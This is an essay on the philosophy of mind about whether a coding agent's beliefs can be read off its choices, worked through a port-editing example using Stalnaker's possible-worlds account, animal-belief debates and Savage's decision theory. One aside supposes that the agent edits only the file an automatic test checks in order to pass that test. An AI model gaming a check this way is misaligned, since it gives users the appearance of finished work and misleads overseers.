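# Whether an AI system's beliefs can be identified from the options its behaviour selects among

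## The question and the notions it uses

People explain each other's actions by citing beliefs and desires. Philosophers have long disagreed about what a belief is, and they now also disagree about whether and how the idea applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which also write software and operate other programs. On one account, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker set out in the 1980s, believing something means being disposed to choose in certain ways, and a belief's content is only as detailed as the believer's choices require. If that is right, an observer could in principle find out what a language model believes by observing which options it takes and which it passes over. The question here is how far this method works, and a small case illustrates most of the difficulties.

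### One edit and several explanations

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and changing the files of a software project. Suppose a user asks such an agent to change a web server's port, the number at which it listens for connections, from 8080 to 9090. Two files in the project, config.yaml and settings.json, each have a line that sets the port to 8080. The agent changes the number in config.yaml, saves the file and writes that it has finished, but leaves settings.json alone.

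The agent may have edited config.yaml because it believes the server reads its port from that file, but other explanations also fit the edit. The agent might believe only that changing config.yaml will change the port, with no view about which file the server reads, since some projects have a start-up script that copies values from one file to another. It might be unsure and have picked the more likely file. It might even think config.yaml is probably the wrong file, and have edited it because a mistake in settings.json would do more damage. If its goal was to pass an automatic test that checks only config.yaml, it would make the same edit whichever file it thought the server read. Or perhaps the edit involves no belief about this server, and the model is repeating a pattern from training text in which many projects keep the port in a file of that name.

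Part of this uncertainty affects people too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of someone who gets to the office and realises they have forgotten their keycard. They believe they left it at home, but it is unclear whether they believe they left it on the bed. There may be a limit to how exactly anyone can state the content of such a belief. Aims are harder to identify in language models than in animals. Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at an animal's aims in most situations, but researchers dispute what drives a language model has, if any. The same paper also observes that a model in ordinary conversation has no firm line between acting and talking, so when it asserts one thing and then the contrary, it is not obvious which should count as its real belief. The port case is easier in this one respect, because the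 edit affects the server whatever the agent later writes about it.

The agent could be asked why it chose config.yaml, but its answer would be further behaviour and might not match what drove the choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) measure the two separately. When an LLM picks one of two options, they compare the feature it names as decisive with the feature that best accounts for the pick according to a statistical model fitted to the LLM's earlier decisions.

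### How a language model comes to edit a file

A language model works on tokens, units of text such as words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the philosophical debates, gives the example of "To be or not to", after which "be" might get the highest probability. The software that runs the model picks a likely token, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer sequence. Pretraining fits the model to an enormous body of text, and posttraining then adapts it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. A model can also use tools by writing a request in a fixed format, for example to replace a line in config.yaml. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the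 text, and the model continues from there. A model can open a web page or fill in a form in the same way. An instance is a model together with one particular context, such as a single conversation or coding job.

The edit to config.yaml is, at one level, a string of tokens, but there may be more to say about it. Pretraining rewards next-token prediction, and some conclude from this that predicting tokens is all a model does. Millière and Buckner call this inference the "redescription fallacy". It ignores posttraining and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system can do. Finding out whether the coding agent keeps track of how this server works requires studying the agent.

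### Worlds, options and outcomes

A possible world is a complete way things could be, down to the last detail. For most purposes one can lump together all the worlds that agree on the facts that matter. Assume, to keep the port case small, that every world the agent needs to consider is of one of these kinds:

- **Direct worlds**, in which the server reads its port from config.yaml.
- **Copy worlds**, in which the server reads settings.json, but a start-up script first copies the port from config.yaml into it.
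- **Separate worlds**, in which the server reads settings.json and nothing copies anything.

The three kinds do not overlap and together leave no world out. A division like that is a partition, and its parts are cells.

A proposition, in Stalnaker's sense, is the set of possible worlds in which something is true. The proposition that the server reads its port from config.yaml is the set of direct worlds. The proposition that editing config.yaml will move the server contains both the direct worlds and the copy worlds. Formal work on language models uses the same idea. The worked example in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) has four world states, in which John has zero, one, two or three cats, and the sentence "John has at least two cats" denotes the set of the last two. Those states are partial descriptions, as are the three kinds of world here.

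An option is something the agent can choose to do, and an outcome is what results from an option in a given world, described only as far as it matters to the agent. If all that matters is whether the port changes, the options of editing one file or the other have these outcomes:

| | Direct worlds | Copy worlds | Separate worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit config.yaml | port changes | port changes | port stays |
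| Edit settings.json | port stays | port stays | port changes |

In a copy world, the script overwrites the edit to settings.json at the next start. A real agent could also edit both files or read the server's code first, and it is hard to say what a language model's options are. With only the two options considered here, the direct and copy columns are identical. The outcomes therefore give a coarser partition, with one cell for the direct and copy worlds and another for the separate worlds.

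Credence is degree of belief, expressed as a probability, and utility is a number for how strongly the agent wants an outcome. An option's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the agent's credence in the worlds where that outcome occurs. If a changed port has utility 1 and an unchanged one 0, and the agent's credences in direct, copy and separate worlds are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, then editing config.yaml has expected utility 0.7 and editing settings.json has 0.3. An agent with credences 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 is 90 per cent confident that the server reads settings.json, but editing config.yaml still has the higher expected utility, 0.6 compared with 0.4.

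Changing an agent's utilities can change which option it should choose, just as changing its credences can. Suppose a wrong edit to settings.json would lock every user out, with utility −3, while a wrong edit to config.yaml would do no harm. An agent with credence 0.7 in the separate worlds expects an edit to config.yaml to fail, but it should still make that edit. Editing config.yaml has an expected utility of 0.3, while editing settings.json has 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.2.

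### Whether, which and the same

Three questions about the coding agent are easily confused. The first is whether it has beliefs at all. The second is which beliefs it has, for example whether it believes that the server reads config.yaml or only that editing that file will work. The third is what would make two systems' beliefs the same, for example those of the agent and of a human developer who makes the same edit.

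Millière and Buckner describe a wide range of views on whether models have beliefs. Some hold that ascribing beliefs to models is a category error, and others that it is a useful fiction. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are realists, who argue that if people can literally say that a model answered their question, they are committed to the beliefs and intentions that answering presupposes. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein take a position between these extremes. Their paper, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examines both internal representations and dispositions to act. On Millière and Buckner's account of their position, the evidence for representations is strong, but the instability of models' outputs from one prompt to another counts against stable beliefs.

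This report is about which beliefs a model has and when two systems share a belief. Much of the work on both questions can proceed without deciding whether models have beliefs at all. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, set aside what belief fundamentally is and ask whether attributing a degree of belief to a model helps an observer predict how it will respond to new prompts. The philosopher David Chalmers likewise speaks of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. But saying what would settle the content of a belief requires some idea of what a belief is, and three views dominate the discussion.

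### Three views of belief

On the dispositional view, to believe something is to have a suitable pattern of dispositions to act and, in some versions, to think and feel. Stalnaker's account is a dispositional one that defines belief and desire together in terms of action. Schwitzgebel presents a recent related view in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. On this view, only fairly accessible facts about an entity determine what it believes, and its deep architecture does not matter. He imagines an alien that is as different from a human inside as it could be, but recoils from plaid dungarees, would buy a pair only as a joke and thinks less of anyone who wears them. It seems right to say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. Schwitzgebel replies to anyone who would reserve "belief" for creatures with human architecture that people would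 soon need another word for what the alien and the human have in common, and that this word would be more useful.

Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience among the accessible facts, so for him a system without any experience is at best a borderline believer. For robots and language models he introduces "belief*", which leaves consciousness out. A model believes* that P if it consistently outputs P when asked, frequently does so when P bears on something else it is writing, rarely denies P or professes ignorance of it, commonly draws the obvious consequences where they matter, and continues to do all this unless new evidence turns up. His robot example is a nurse's assistant whose pills are secretly moved from their drawer. Saying that the robot thinks the pills are still there explains why, at pill time, it rolls to the old drawer, tells others that the pills are there, and starts a search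 or calls for help when it finds none.

By this standard, the edit to config.yaml is only one of many behaviours that bear on what the coding agent believes*. The agent believes* that the server reads its port from that file if the agent would also say so when asked, would look there first when the server came up on the wrong port, and would not act on the opposite assumption in its next job on the same project. Schwitzgebel found the models of early 2025 too erratic for belief* on many topics. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element lies two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and ended the same reply with cobalt. He thought the models were stable enough for belief* on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The models he tried are now old, so his examples are weak evidence about current ones, but the test does not depend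 on those examples.

Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. According to Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a hypothesis does this, roughly, when it is sufficiently simpler than the alternatives and makes accurate enough predictions across a wide enough range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. Saying that a person wants coffee is far simpler than describing their cells and loses little accuracy, whereas saying that an apple wants to reach the ground predicts its behaviour less well than gravitation does. Lederman and Mahowald apply the test to a case in which GPT-4, asked to choose a historical figure and invent a new name for them, described the life of "Marion Starlight", recognisably Robespierre.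 The hypothesis that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre explains both what it wrote and how it would answer further questions about Starlight. They do not claim to have established interpretationism, but they conclude that anyone who gives the view some credence should take such cases as some evidence that language models have beliefs.

The two views are close because, on both, a system's beliefs depend on what it does and would do. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) conclude that "language agents" have beliefs on all viable versions of interpretationism and all viable versions of dispositionalism that don't require conscious experience. Their main example is a simulated town where each inhabitant consists of a language model and a written record of observations, plans and goals. One inhabitant, whose description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's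 Day party, invited the others and asked what activities they would like. Little besides that goal connects these conversations.

On the representational view, to believe that P is to have an internal representation with the content P that plays the causal role of a belief. Schwitzgebel, who opposes this view, has written that probably most contemporary philosophers of mind hold some form of it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents also have beliefs on this view, because the sentences in an agent's written memory have meanings and directly affect what it does. Their argument applies to a coding agent that keeps a file of notes with the line "port is set in config.yaml". An agent without notes would need the representation in the model's internal states, and what those states must be like is disputed.

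Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, add the condition that a belief must have truth as its standard of correctness. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant is making a mistake, but someone who only imagines it is not. They argue that in a model with pretraining alone, the only standard for an internal state is how well it helps to predict text, so even an accurate internal model of the world would not consist of beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers can supply the missing standard. On this view, whether the coding agent believes anything about the port depends partly on its training history, and that history cannot be learned from the edit.

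### Choice-relative accounts

An account of belief is "choice-relative" if it holds that the content of a belief is fixed only relative to the outcomes the agent is choosing among. The term describes a family of accounts and does not name a school. Schwitzgebel, Lederman and Mahowald, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss related views without using the term, and Stalnaker's 1984 definition of belief does not use it either.

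On an account of this kind, the agent's belief in the port case, relative to the choice between the two edits, need not distinguish direct worlds from copy worlds. If the user then asks the agent to delete whichever file the server does not read, the distinction matters, because deleting settings.json is harmless in a direct world and breaks the server in a copy world. A defender of a choice-relative account then has to say whether the agent had the finer belief all along or acquired it only with the new request.

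## Stalnaker's account of belief and when two agents share one

Stalnaker (1984) set out his account in *Inquiry*, a book about how people acquire and change their beliefs. He argued for a "pragmatic" approach to the mind, which starts from what thinkers do, and against a "linguistic" one, which models thought on speech.

### Belief and desire defined together

Stalnaker defines belief and desire as a pair. An agent desires that P if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if its beliefs were true. It believes that P if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires if P, along with its other beliefs, were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote both definitions alongside a similar one by Ruth Barcan Marcus, on which a believer is disposed to act as if P were so, given its desires, needs and circumstances. Stalnaker's definitions are circular because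 each uses the notion that the other defines. How serious a problem this is remains a separate question, and this section assumes for now that an observer already knows what the agent wants.

The definition goes wrong without the words "along with its other beliefs". Suppose the coding agent wants the port to change and is disposed to edit config.yaml. The edit would satisfy that desire in a direct world and, because of the start-up script, in a copy world too. If we tested one proposition at a time, we would have to conclude that the agent believes it is in a direct world and also believes it is in a copy world, but no world is both.

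The problem disappears if one starts with everything the agent believes. *Content as Possible Worlds* (2008), a blog post about *Inquiry*, quotes the passage in which Stalnaker represents a whole belief state as a set of possible worlds and treats individual beliefs as properties of that state. An agent believes that P if its belief state contains no world where P is false. As far as the edit shows, the agent's belief state contains both direct worlds and copy worlds. Editing config.yaml will change the port in all of these worlds, so the agent believes that the edit will change the port. It does not believe that the server reads config.yaml, because that is true in only some of them.

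A person can hold a belief of this kind without having thought about it. They can believe that P because the alternatives to P have never occurred to them. Stalnaker observes that with riddles and many serious problems, people often need only think of the solution to see that it is right.

In a later paper, *Mental Content and Linguistic Form*, Stalnaker (1990) also requires a belief to have the right connection to its subject matter. A state carries the information that P if the fact that P caused it and the agent would not have been in that state otherwise. Since beliefs can be false, he requires only that the state would carry the information under normal conditions, which include the agent working normally. The information must also be available to guide how the agent acts on its wants. By this standard, a coding agent that edits config.yaml in every project, whatever the project's files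 contain, has no belief about this particular server even when the edit works.

Stalnaker's account requires little of a believer's internal structure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that on this account even a simple program trained by rewards could have beliefs, if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals.

### Why the contents are not sentences

Whether an action would satisfy a desire depends on what the world is like, not on how it is described. If two sentences are true in exactly the same possible worlds, an action that succeeds wherever one is true also succeeds wherever the other is. Definitions of belief in terms of successful action therefore lead naturally to treating a belief's content as a set of possible worlds. They also have awkward consequences for beliefs about mathematics and about things with two names, which many philosophers take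 as proof that contents must be finer-grained than sets of worlds.

One could distinguish contents more finely by giving them the structure of a sentence, so that a belief has parts arranged as the words are. In the 1990 paper Stalnaker asks what fact about a believer such a structure would describe. One possibility is how the believer stores the information. In his example, Angus believes that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London. When Angus wants to take the shorter trip from Edinburgh to either city and doesn't care which, he goes to Liverpool. If asked, he says without hesitation that Liverpool is closer. But he may store the information as a mental map, or in some inner code whose structure is nothing like English. Stalnaker thinks it would be absurd to conclude from this that Angus lacks the belief, because people who ascribe beliefs to one another are not guessing at how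 the information is stored.

Defenders of stored sentences can reply that Angus may have his belief as a disposition to form the sentence when the matter comes up. They already explain other beliefs that people never stored as sentences this way, such as the belief that no aardvark weighs more than an aircraft carrier. Stalnaker answers that even when Angus hears the question in English and says yes, he need only work out the structure of the English sentence and can go on storing the geography as a map.

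The structure might instead reflect how the believer would put the belief into words. Creatures without language would then have no beliefs. Stalnaker imagines a species of Martians who hatch long after their parents have died and never meet another of their kind. They observe, experiment and form hypotheses about their environment, but have no use for communication and keep no written records. It is hard to deny that they have beliefs, and what they would say if they could speak depends on which language we imagine giving them.

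Stalnaker accepts that a belief can depend on language. Someone who has never heard of the town of Berdichev can learn from a friend that Balzac was married there. The resulting belief is about Berdichev only because the friend's word refers to that town, and it carries information because, under normal conditions, what people say is true. The belief depends on language for its content, but it isn't about language, and the person may store it as a mark on a mental map. Balzac's wife could have had the same belief without relying on anyone's words. Likewise, a coding agent could learn which file the server reads from the project's documentation, and a developer could learn the same thing by watching the server start.

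### Whether animal beliefs have definite contents

A view on which only speakers can have beliefs also excludes dogs, and Davidson accepted that. *Davidson on Believers*, which argues against him, points out that he denied animals only beliefs, desires and other attitudes to propositions, not every cognitive capacity. Davidson's paper "Rational Animals" discusses Norman Malcolm's story of a dog chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm thought anyone watching would rightly say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

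But suppose the oak is also the oldest tree around. Does the dog think the cat went up the oldest tree, or up the same tree as last time? Notes from the Wired, a blog that summarises the argument, concludes that these questions make no sense. Davidson's wider reason, in passages Stalnaker quotes, is that nobody can make detailed sense of a person's beliefs without making sense of what the person says. Stalnaker suspects that part of the motive is reluctance to admit states that no one could check for.

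Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, illustrates the difficulty with a dog called Fido, who has watched his master bury a meaty bone and is now digging at the spot. It seems natural to say that Fido believes there is a meaty bone in the yard, even though he knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the collarbone of a blue whale, and he couldn't tell a real bone from a plastic one covered in flavoured soy protein. Nobody would say that a human had the concept of a bone if they were as ignorant as Fido and could never learn better. The same goes for the concepts of meat, yards and burying.

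The philosopher David Armstrong had suggested that people don't yet know what dogs' concepts are, but that animal psychologists might one day find out. Stich imagines that they have a complete list of the shapes, textures and organic molecules that set off Fido's bone-recognising behaviour. He argues that it would still be wrong to say Fido believes there is an object with those molecules in front of him, since only someone who knew some chemistry could believe that. In Stich's view, people can give a specific content to another creature's belief only when that creature shares much of their network of beliefs.

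Stich argues both for and against the view that animals have beliefs, and does not choose between them. The dog Fido has states that interact with his desires and perceptions as beliefs do, but nobody can state their content, and the ordinary concept of belief does not settle whether such states count. Counting them means accepting beliefs that have no content and so no obvious truth value. If they are excluded, a scientist of the distant future who explains a theory unlike anything known today would have no beliefs about it. Readers have placed Stich on both sides of the debate. Starzak and Newen's *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* lists him with Davidson among those who infer from animals' lack of language that they have no beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* lists him among those who argue for animal thought on the grounds that common-sense psychology explains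 what animals do.

Stalnaker's account offers a solution, because a set of worlds can be definite even if no convenient sentence expresses it. The belief state of Malcolm's dog is the set of worlds in which barking up the oak would help it get the cat. The oak is the oldest tree around in some of these worlds but not in others, so the dog neither believes that the cat went up the oldest tree nor believes that it went up a younger one. The answer to Davidson's question is therefore no. The dog's belief is false because the cat is in the maple, which puts the actual world outside the set.

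The same reasoning applies to Stich's list of molecules. An observer can use the list to identify which worlds Fido treats alike. The observer can describe those worlds using chemistry without supposing that Fido knows any, just as someone can describe Angus's belief in English without supposing that Angus stores it in English. Stich is right that "there is a meaty bone in the yard" fits Fido's belief badly, since the sentence distinguishes real bones from good imitations and Fido doesn't, but this doesn't show that the belief has no content.

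*Inquiry* discusses partial understanding using the example of a child who says that his daddy is a doctor. The child knows little about what doctors do, but he understands his words to some extent because he can divide a limited range of possibilities in the right way. As he learns more, he can divide a larger range. *Content as Possible Worlds* presents this as an argument about animals as well as children. *Thoughts Animals Can Think*, a thesis on animal belief, also draws on Stalnaker to answer the claim that no one can attribute precise enough contents to creatures that cannot express their beliefs, which it calls the "specificity argument". But it favours a rival account by Jon Barwise and John Perry, which uses situations instead of complete worlds.

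Which worlds belong in Fido's belief state also depends on what he wants. If he only wants something with the right taste to chew, digging succeeds in worlds with a soy-covered imitation bone, so those worlds belong in the set. If he wants nourishment that only a real bone provides, digging fails in those worlds, so they don't belong. An observer who doesn't know what Fido wants cannot tell which set is right.

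### From options to a partition

The ages of trees make no difference to Malcolm's dog because nothing the dog can do depends on them. We can make this idea exact by deriving the relevant distinctions from an agent's options. The derivation below is a reconstruction, since Stalnaker's definitions mention dispositions to act but give no rule for getting from a list of options to a division of worlds.

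Let W be the set of worlds under consideration and A the set of options the agent has. Treat each option a as a function that takes a world and returns an outcome, so that a(w) is what results from choosing a in world w. Put two worlds w and v in the same cell if

a(w) = a(v) for every option a in A.

Two worlds are in the same cell exactly when every option has the same outcome in both, so these cells form a partition.

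Suppose, in the port case, that there is no start-up script and that one of two colleagues, Ana or Bo, wrote the file the server reads. That gives four kinds of world, and we can safely treat each kind as a single world. The agent can edit either file. It might also be able to message Ana or Bo to ask for the author's approval, and the result would then depend on whether the request reaches the author.

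| Option | config.yaml, by Ana | config.yaml, by Bo | settings.json, by Ana | settings.json, by Bo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit config.yaml | port changes | port changes | port stays | port stays |
| Edit settings.json | port stays | port stays | port changes | port changes |
| Message Ana | reaches author | misses author | reaches author | misses author |
| Message Bo | misses author | reaches author | misses author | reaches author |

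If the agent can only edit, just the top two rows matter. The two config.yaml worlds have the same outcomes in those rows, as do the two settings.json worlds, which gives two cells. Relative to this choice, the agent can believe that the server reads config.yaml. It cannot believe that Ana wrote the file, because no cell or combination of cells contains just the worlds in which she did. If the agent can also send messages, all four columns differ, so there are four cells. Adding only "message Ana" would also produce four cells, because the outcome of messaging Ana in each world determines the outcome of messaging Bo.

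Relative to a partition, a proposition can be the content of a belief if it is made up of whole cells. With n cells there are 2ⁿ such propositions, including the one true in every world and the one true in none. The edits alone therefore allow only four propositions, while the edits and messages together allow sixteen. Adding an option or describing the outcomes in more detail can split a cell but never merge two. If each option has the same outcome in every world, there is one cell, and the agent's choice does not depend on any fact about the world.

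The agent's desires help determine which outcomes count as the same. If the agent doesn't care who receives its message, then "reaches author" and "misses author" are the same outcome, and the four cells shrink back to two. The rule can also make distinctions that no choice depends on. Suppose the agent prefers files by Ana, whatever it does. The result of each edit then differs between Ana's worlds and Bo's, so the edits alone yield four cells. But the extra value is the same for both edits, so who wrote the file can't affect which edit is better. Someone who wants only the distinctions that could matter to the choice should compare the utility difference u(a, w) − u(b, w) across worlds for each pair of options a and b. Here that gives two cells again.

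Stalnaker defines belief by dispositions, so the agent may have had a belief about the author before anyone gave it a way to send messages. It may already have been disposed to message Ana, in which case the messages only revealed the belief. But a new option can also lead the agent to consider a possibility it had overlooked. Mandelkern's course handout *Mind & Language* (2026) cites Stalnaker for the example of an absent-minded detective who believes that the butler did it and hasn't thought of the chauffeur. If he did think of the chauffeur, he might become less confident that it was the butler.

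Suppose the detective can charge the butler or let him go. The only distinction that matters to this choice is between worlds where the butler is guilty and worlds where he is innocent, and the detective has ruled out the latter. If he can also charge the chauffeur, the worlds where the butler is innocent split into those where the chauffeur did it and those where neither did. The detective might now leave open that the chauffeur did it, even though he had ruled out all the worlds where the butler is innocent. Mandelkern describes the detective's state with a model by the philosopher Seth Yalcin, in which the partition of worlds comes from a question that is salient in the context. The detective has made up his mind about whether the butler did it, but not about which of the butler, the chauffeur or neither did. Whether the partition comes from the agent's options or from a question, we can't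 work out what the agent believes relative to a finer partition just from what it believes relative to a coarser one.

### What sharing a belief requires

Two agents share a belief when they distinguish the same alternatives and leave the same ones open. If their partitions are the same, the second condition means that both agents have ruled out exactly the same cells.

Two agents can draw the same distinctions without sharing a belief. Suppose two coding agents both want to change a server's port, and each can edit only one of two files, config.yaml or settings.json. One is sure the server reads config.yaml and edits that file, while the other is equally sure it reads settings.json and edits that one. They have the same options with the same outcomes, so they have the same partition, but they disagree about the only thing their choice depends on, namely which file the server reads. If drawing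 the same distinctions were enough for sharing a belief, two people who disagree about whether it is raining would share one, because both distinguish rain from dry weather.

Two agents that have ruled out the same worlds can still differ in the distinctions they draw among the rest. Suppose one agent can only edit, while another can also send messages. Both have ruled out the worlds where the server reads settings.json, and both believe that it reads config.yaml. The second agent is undecided about whether Ana or Bo wrote the file, which matters to what it should do. The author makes no difference to the first agent's choice. So the two agents share a belief about the server without being in the same overall state.

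The condition is stricter for degrees of belief. An agent that gives the config.yaml cell a probability of 0.6 and the settings.json cell 0.4 leaves both open, and so does an agent with the figures reversed. But if both care only about changing the port, they will edit different files. Agents who share degrees of belief must therefore agree on the probability of every cell. Even then, they may choose differently if their utilities differ.

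These conditions do not concern words, concepts or the agent's internal workings, so a defender of the account can say that a person, a dog and a language model share a belief. The difficulty is that these three agents seldom have the same options.

### Agents with different options

The natural way to compare two agents with different partitions is to keep only the distinctions they share. This gives the finest partition that both of theirs refine, where one partition refines another if each of its cells lies wholly inside a cell of the other. We can construct it by linking any two worlds that at least one agent fails to distinguish, then putting worlds connected by a chain of links into the same cell. A new cell is open for an agent if it contains a cell that was open in that agent's original partition. The agents share a belief if they leave the same new cells open and rule out at least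 one.

Suppose the dog's owner also missed the cat's swerve. The owner has choices that depend on whether the cat is up the oak, such as whether to fetch a ladder, and others that depend on the age of the tree. The owner's partition therefore refines the dog's, and the finest partition that both refine is the dog's own. In that partition, both leave open only the cell where the cat is up the oak, so they share the belief that it is there, whatever else the owner believes about the tree.

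The method gives a less welcome result when the agents' distinctions cut across each other. Suppose one coding agent can only edit the two files, and another can only message Ana or Bo. The editing agent does not distinguish Ana's config.yaml world from Bo's, the messaging agent does not distinguish Bo's config.yaml world from Bo's settings.json world, and the editing agent does not distinguish Bo's settings.json world from Ana's. These links connect all four worlds, so the common partition has a single cell. Both agents would leave that cell open whatever they believed, so the condition has to require that they rule something out. Otherwise they would count as sharing a belief merely because neither has ruled out every world.

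One could instead compare the two agents on all four cells, since each agent's partition can be described in terms of that finer one. If the editing agent is sure of config.yaml and the messaging agent is sure of Ana, the first leaves open the two config.yaml worlds and the second leaves open Ana's two worlds. This correctly makes their beliefs compatible but different. But it also treats the editing agent as undecided about who wrote the file, while on the choice-relative account the agent has no view on that question, not even an undecided one. The coarser comparison avoids that mistake but can leave out nearly everything the agents believe.

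This can happen even when the distinctions are related. In the start-up script example, with its direct, copy and separate worlds, suppose a developer who is certain that the world is direct is deciding whether to delete settings.json. Deleting it is harmless only in a direct world, so her choice distinguishes direct worlds from the other two kinds. The coding agent's choice between edits distinguishes separate worlds from the other two kinds. Because the agent does not distinguish direct from copy, and the developer does not distinguish copy from separate, the common partition again has one cell. On this account, they therefore share no belief about the server, although anyone who is certain that the server reads config.yaml would surely agree with the agent that editing config.yaml will work.

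A defender can reply that this takes too narrow a view of the developer's options, because she would edit config.yaml if someone asked her to change the port. If that choice counts among her dispositions, her partition distinguishes copy worlds from separate ones. It then refines the agent's partition, so the two share the belief after all. This is a good reply, and it fits Stalnaker's definitions, which do not limit an agent's dispositions to the choice it faces. But an observer would then need to know how both agents would act in situations they may never meet, and the detective's case shows that being put in a new situation can change what an agent believes.

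## How far an agent's choices determine its beliefs

We could compare agents' beliefs in the port case only because we assumed we knew what each agent wanted. If an observer has to work out the desires as well, a single choice reveals almost nothing. Suppose a changed port has utility 1, a wrong edit to config.yaml costs the agent L, and a wrong edit to settings.json costs it M. Let p be its credence that editing config.yaml will work. An agent that maximises expected utility will edit config.yaml if

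p(1 + M) > (1 − p)(1 + L).

Suppose an agent wants to change a port from 8080 and edits config.yaml rather than settings.json. Let p be its credence that config.yaml is the file that sets the port. If a correct edit has utility 1 and a wrong edit has utility 0, p must be above 0.5. If a wrong edit to settings.json has utility −3 instead, p only has to be above 0.2. If a wrong edit to config.yaml is the one with utility −3, p has to be above 0.8. An agent that wants the port to stay at 8080, but must edit one of the files, will pick config.yaml if p is below 0.5. So the edit fits any credence from 0 to 1 if the observer can assign the agent any utilities.

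Watching the agent make many choices with different stakes narrows down the credences and utilities it could have. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s tried to show that enough choices would determine both.

### What Ramsey and Savage showed

Ramsey began with an event that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as how a coin lands. The agent chooses between two bets, one that gives the better of two prizes on heads and the worse on tails, and one that does the reverse. If the agent is indifferent between the bets whatever the prizes are, its credence in heads must be 0.5. The observer can then use the coin to measure utility. If the agent is indifferent between having B for certain and tossing the coin for A or C, B's utility is halfway between those of A and C. Repeating this step makes the scale as fine as the observer likes. With that scale, the observer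 can measure the agent's credence in anything else. Suppose a bet gives the agent a prize of utility 1 if the server reads config.yaml and a prize of utility 0 if it doesn't. If the agent is indifferent between this bet and having something of utility 0.7 for certain, its credence that the server reads config.yaml is 0.7.

Savage did not use the coin. His "acts" are functions from states of the world to outcomes, like the rows of the earlier tables, and his agent has preferences over all such functions. His axioms require that the agent can rank all the acts without cycles, and that where two acts have the same outcome in some state, that outcome doesn't affect which act the agent prefers. Several axioms concern constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state. As Gaifman and Liu (2015) explain in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, the agent's preference between two constant acts, given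 that some event occurs, must not depend on which event it is, and the agent must prefer at least one constant act to another. Savage also required that the agent's choice of which event to bet on stay the same when the prize changes.

From these axioms and some technical conditions, Savage proved that exactly one credence function p fits the agent's preferences, together with a utility function u that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. With a finite number of states, the agent prefers whichever act f has the higher value of

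Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

where f(s) is the outcome of f in state s and the sum runs over all the states. In this formula, the utility of an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs. The uniqueness of p depends on that feature.

### The same choices from different credences

Suppose there are two states. In state 1 the server reads config.yaml, and in state 2 it reads settings.json. An agent "wins" if it moves the port, and losing has utility 0. A confident agent has credences of 0.8 and 0.2 in the two states and gives winning a utility of 1 in both. An undecided agent has credences of 0.5 and 0.5, but gives winning a utility of 1.6 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2. These are their expected utilities:

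| Option | Confident agent | Undecided agent |
|---|---|---|
| Win in both states | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 | 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1 |
| Win in state 1 only | 0.8 | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 |
| Win in state 2 only | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Win in neither state | 0 | 0 |

The agents rank all the options the same way. They also agree about any lottery over these options, because its expected utility is an average of the figures in the table.

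Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short general proof. Take any agent with credences p, none of them zero, and a utility function u. Choose any other credences q, again with no zeros, and define a new utility function for each state:

u_s(x) = (p(s) / q(s)) · u(x).

Then q(s) · u_s(f(s)) = p(s) · u(f(s)) in every state, so every act has the same expected utility as before. For example, an observer could assign the agent equal credence in every state and adjust the utilities to match its choices exactly.

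Savage's axioms do not exclude the rescaled pair, because they are conditions on preferences and the preferences have not changed. They rule out an agent that prefers winning in one state and losing in another, but allow one that prefers winning in both and cares about it four times as much in one of them. Baccelli adds that Ramsey's coin doesn't solve the problem. If the agent cares more about prizes when the coin lands heads, its indifference between the two arrangements does not show that its credence is 0.5. He illustrates this with a currency example from Schervish and colleagues. Suppose a bettor's choices about dollar prizes suggest a credence of ½ in some event, and that a euro will be worth one dollar if the event happens and two dollars if it doesn't. The bettor's choices about euro prizes will then suggest a credence of ⅓. The choices don't show which currency has the same value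 to the bettor whether or not the event happens.

New evidence doesn't distinguish the confident agent from the undecided one either. Suppose both see a log entry that is three times as likely if the server reads settings.json. By Bayes' rule, the confident agent's credences become 4/7 and 3/7, and the undecided agent's become 1/4 and 3/4. Multiplying each credence by the utility of winning in that state gives a ratio of 4 to 3 for both agents, so they still make the same choices.

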